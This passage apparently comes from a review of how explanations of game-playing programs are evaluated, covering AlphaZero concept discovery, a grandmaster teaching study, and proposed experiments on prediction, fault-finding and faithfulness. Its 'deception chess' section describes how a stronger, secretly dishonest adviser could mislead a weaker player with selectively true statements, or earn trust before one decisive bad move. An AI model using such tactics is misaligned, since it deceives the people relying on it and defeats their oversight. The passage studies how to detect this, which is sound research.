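Here z⁺(t) and z⁻(t) are the activations after t plies of the better and worse lines, and T is the number of plies compared. The norm ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights, and keeping it small makes most of them zero. In practice the condition needs a margin, since a vector of zeros would satisfy it as written. For example, suppose a layer has two activations, with values (3, 1) then (4, 2) along the better line and (1, 1) then (2, 5) along the worse one. The vector (1, 0) meets the condition because 3 is above 1 and 4 is above 2, but (0, 1) fails at the second step, where 2 is below 5.

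The researchers reversed the inequality for plans that are good because they prevent something. They also compared the better line with several worse ones that branch off at different points, which reduces the chance that a vector fits by accident. They looked for difficult ideas in positions from AlphaZero's games where two versions of the network, 75 rating points apart, chose different moves.

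Most of the resulting vectors were useless for teaching, so the researchers filtered them in two steps. The first step tested whether each concept could be taught to another network. For each concept, they collected positions in which the same vector separated the better line from a worse one. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version's first choice in less than 20 per cent of these positions. They trained it to imitate the final version on some of the positions and tested it on the rest. A second student trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games, to show how much imitating a stronger player would help in general. Students learned faster from positions that shared a concept, and they also improved more on random positions. This step removed 97.6 per cent of the concepts.

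The second step tested novelty. The researchers recorded the network's activations on AlphaZero's games and on games between human grandmasters, and found the main directions in which each set varied. They then measured how well each set of directions could reconstruct a concept's vector:

novelty = error with the human directions − error with AlphaZero's directions

They kept a concept only if this difference was positive for every number of directions they tried, which removed another 27.1 per cent. About 17 of 1,000 original vectors would remain after both steps.

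A positive score means that a concept fits the network's representations of AlphaZero's games better than those of human games. People may already have had the idea. Schut and colleagues note that any description in words will sound familiar to players, and that a concept may be new only in where and how it applies.

In one of the puzzles, a grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first moves the bishop to g5, provokes a black pawn to h6, and then retreats to e3. Several moves later, White gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop, nine points of material for about six. White then stands better because the pawn on h6 weakens Black's king, but would be lost if the pawn had not moved there. Like Coplan's, this comparison shows the purpose of a move, here the detour to g5, by leaving it out.

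### Four grandmasters

The four participants were all current or former world champions of some kind, ranked in the top 0.004 per cent of internationally ranked players. Each worked on a different set of three or four concepts. They first tried four puzzles for each concept, then studied AlphaZero's preferred lines for those puzzles, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody described the concepts to them in words or told them which puzzles shared a concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

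| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

All four improved, and the overall success rate rose from 25 to 47 per cent. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which would make a chance result extremely unlikely. That standard error is hard to reconcile with their other figures, in which eight rises and two falls produce a net gain of 11 puzzles. The changes would be as similar in size as possible if five of the rises were 2 puzzles and the other three rises and both falls were 1 puzzle. Even then, treating each concept as one observation gives a standard error of about 0.32. The gain would still be unlikely to be chance,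 but the evidence is much weaker than it would be with a standard error of 0.12. Several concepts also shared a grandmaster, so the 13 results are not fully independent.

Without a control group, it is also unclear what caused the gain. The researchers divided the puzzles between the two tests at random, which prevents a systematic difference in difficulty, but each test had only four puzzles per concept, so one set could easily have been harder by chance. They also mention overthinking, and the possibility that the lesson only prepared the grandmasters to look for complex and counterintuitive moves. They consider this second possibility less likely because grandmasters routinely search for such moves.

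The human experiment lacked the control used in the experiment on networks. Half of the grandmasters could have studied AlphaZero's lines for other concepts, chosen to be equally surprising. If they had improved just as much on the final puzzles, the grandmasters would have learned something general, such as to distrust the natural move. Because there were only four participants and the puzzles were long, each grandmaster could instead have served as their own control by studying two concepts and being tested on four. Schut and colleagues fairly call their result a proof of concept. It shows that very strong players can come to agree with AlphaZero more often after studying its lines, but not that they learned the particular concepts the vectors represent.

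### Predicting what the program will play

The grandmasters' scores measure agreement with AlphaZero, so they could reflect a better understanding of chess, a better understanding of AlphaZero, or both. This problem affects any study of a program much stronger than its users, because people choose the program's moves more often as they improve at the game, even if they learn nothing about how the program works.

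Suppose a program plays the best move in 90 of 100 test positions. Someone who knows the best move in every position, but nothing about the program, will predict 90 per cent of its moves. An explanation of the program could improve this person's predictions only in the other ten positions. A study of prediction should therefore report those positions separately, and ask people what the program will play as well as what they would play themselves.

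In one ending from Haque and colleagues' study, Leela moved its king instead of making the winning pawn move. This ending would be a good test item. A player who had mastered it would wrongly predict the pawn move, unless they also knew that the network's value estimates were higher for the king move and that the search was too short to correct them.

Displays of the search tree could supply this kind of information, but only if people know how the program uses it. If the program plays the move with the most visits, a user who assumes it plays the move with the highest average will predict the wrong move whenever the two differ. Researchers could also ask people what the program would play with ten times as many simulations, to test whether they can predict the effect of an intervention. The program's ordinary games cannot show that effect.

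In Madumal and colleagues' StarCraft study, people with causal explanations predicted the agent's actions better. But the explanations came from a model of the game, so people could have used them to work out a sensible action and assumed the agent would take it. To rule this out, the researchers would have needed situations in which the agent didn't take the sensible action.

### Finding a program's mistakes

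The curling and endgame studies treated the program's recommendations as correct. Das and Chernova let participants reject the highlighted move, but Stockfish had chosen it as the best one, so following it was a good policy. Neither experiment can show whether the explanations would have helped anyone notice bad advice. The explanations might even have made bad advice harder to notice by giving people a reason to accept it.

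A direct test needs a program with known faults. A researcher could change an evaluation so that it overrates exposed kings, for example, and give reviewers the program's moves, its search tree or its written explanations. In a structured review, everyone would answer the same questions after each move: what line the program expected, what happened, and what would account for any difference. Two measures are necessary:

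- recall = faults found / faults present
- precision = real faults reported / all faults reported

If a program has ten faults and a reviewer reports 12, of which six are real, the reviewer has found 60 per cent of the faults (recall) and 50 per cent of the reports are correct (precision). A reviewer who objected to everything could reach perfect recall, so scoring by recall alone would reward reviewers for reporting too many faults. Some reviewers should also examine an unaltered copy of the program, to show how many faults people report when none have been planted.

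The hardest faults to find are those that leave the move unchanged, like the mistaken score for b2 in the small tree, because reviewers who see only the moves can't detect them. A faithful explanation, which cites b2, should help reviewers more than one that cites b3, which is correct about the game but doesn't reflect the program's reasoning. Comparing the two would be a useful experiment.

Poor explanations can also distract people from the game. In the curling study, 64 per cent of the comments from people who saw only the shot considered how the opponent might reply, compared with 43 per cent from people who saw uninformative counterfactuals. The two groups' test scores were almost the same, and few people in the second group commented, so this is only weak evidence. The result agrees with Puri and colleagues' finding that club players solved fewer puzzles with bad saliency maps than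 with no maps.

### When the adviser wants you to lose

In deception chess, a weaker player receives advice from stronger players, at least one of whom secretly wants them to lose. Bad advice from that adviser is deliberate, unlike a faulty program's mistakes. The advisers explain their recommendations, and the weaker player has to decide whom to believe. The game models a person relying on a system that is stronger than they are and possibly dishonest.

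A dishonest adviser can mislead a player using only true statements. In the small tree, they could recommend B because b1 leaves the program three pawns ahead. An honest adviser could then point out b2, and a player who can follow one reply on the board will see what the dishonest adviser left out. When the refutation is ten moves long, or depends on a judgement only strong players can make, a weaker player has to rely on how convincing each adviser sounds.

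The result of the game is a poor measure of whether the explanations helped. A player could trust the wrong adviser and still win because the opponent blundered, or trust the right one and lose through their own mistake. A dishonest adviser may also give good moves for most of the game to earn trust, then one bad move at the critical moment. A more informative measure is the player's choice each time the advisers disagree, along with how much the worse move would weaken the player's position.

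A few games would prove little. A player who guesses which of three advisers is honest will be right a third of the time, and will be right three games in a row once in 27 attempts. Counting individual decisions gives more data, but decisions within a game are related, because a player who has come to trust one adviser will keep following them. Even if the decisions were independent, a player choosing at random between two moves would follow the honest adviser in at least 14 of 20 disagreements almost 6 per cent of the time.

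The experiment also needs a condition in which the advisers name their moves without giving reasons. If players do better with reasons, the explanations helped them recognise honest advice. If they do worse, the dishonest advisers gained more from the chance to explain than the honest ones did. Without this comparison, a loss could simply mean the positions were too difficult for the player.

### Telling good teaching from a faithful explanation

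A fact about the game can help people play better even if the program never used it. People who learned to hide rocks behind guards did better on the curling test whether or not protection influenced KR-UCT's choice.

A researcher could test that last question by changing the rules of the game. In the study, players may not remove guards until five rocks have been played, which makes an early guard valuable. The researcher could let players remove guards at any time in the simulator, then run KR-UCT again on the training position. If it no longer sent the rock behind the guard, its choice probably depended on the protection. If it still did, protection would be a doubtful explanation of the shot, though the lesson would remain good advice under the normal rules.

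AlphaZero's concepts need a similar test. The vectors come from comparing better lines with worse ones, so they may reflect something that accompanies AlphaZero's preferences without causing them. The teachability test does not settle this, because the networks and the grandmasters learned from AlphaZero's moves and never used the vectors. A researcher could remove the direction of a concept's vector from the activations at every position in the search and see whether AlphaZero stops playing the moves in that concept's puzzles. Removing random directions of the same size should have less effect, and so should removing the vector in puzzles for other concepts.

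An experiment could measure both teaching and faithfulness by using two programs that often play the same moves for different reasons. For example, one program's evaluation might give most weight to king safety and the other's to pawn structure. The researcher would select positions in which both programs choose the same move and that move improves both features. Some participants would read explanations that mention the king, and others would read ones that mention the pawns. Both explanations would accurately describe the move's effects, but each would be faithful to only one program.

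Afterwards, everyone chooses moves in new positions, then predicts each program's moves in positions where the two disagree. Both sets of explanations could improve people's play by the same amount. But if people use what they have read, those who read about the king should predict the first program's moves better, and those who read about the pawns should predict the second's better. The researcher could also tell half of each group that the explanations came from the other program. This should make their predictions worse without affecting how well they play.
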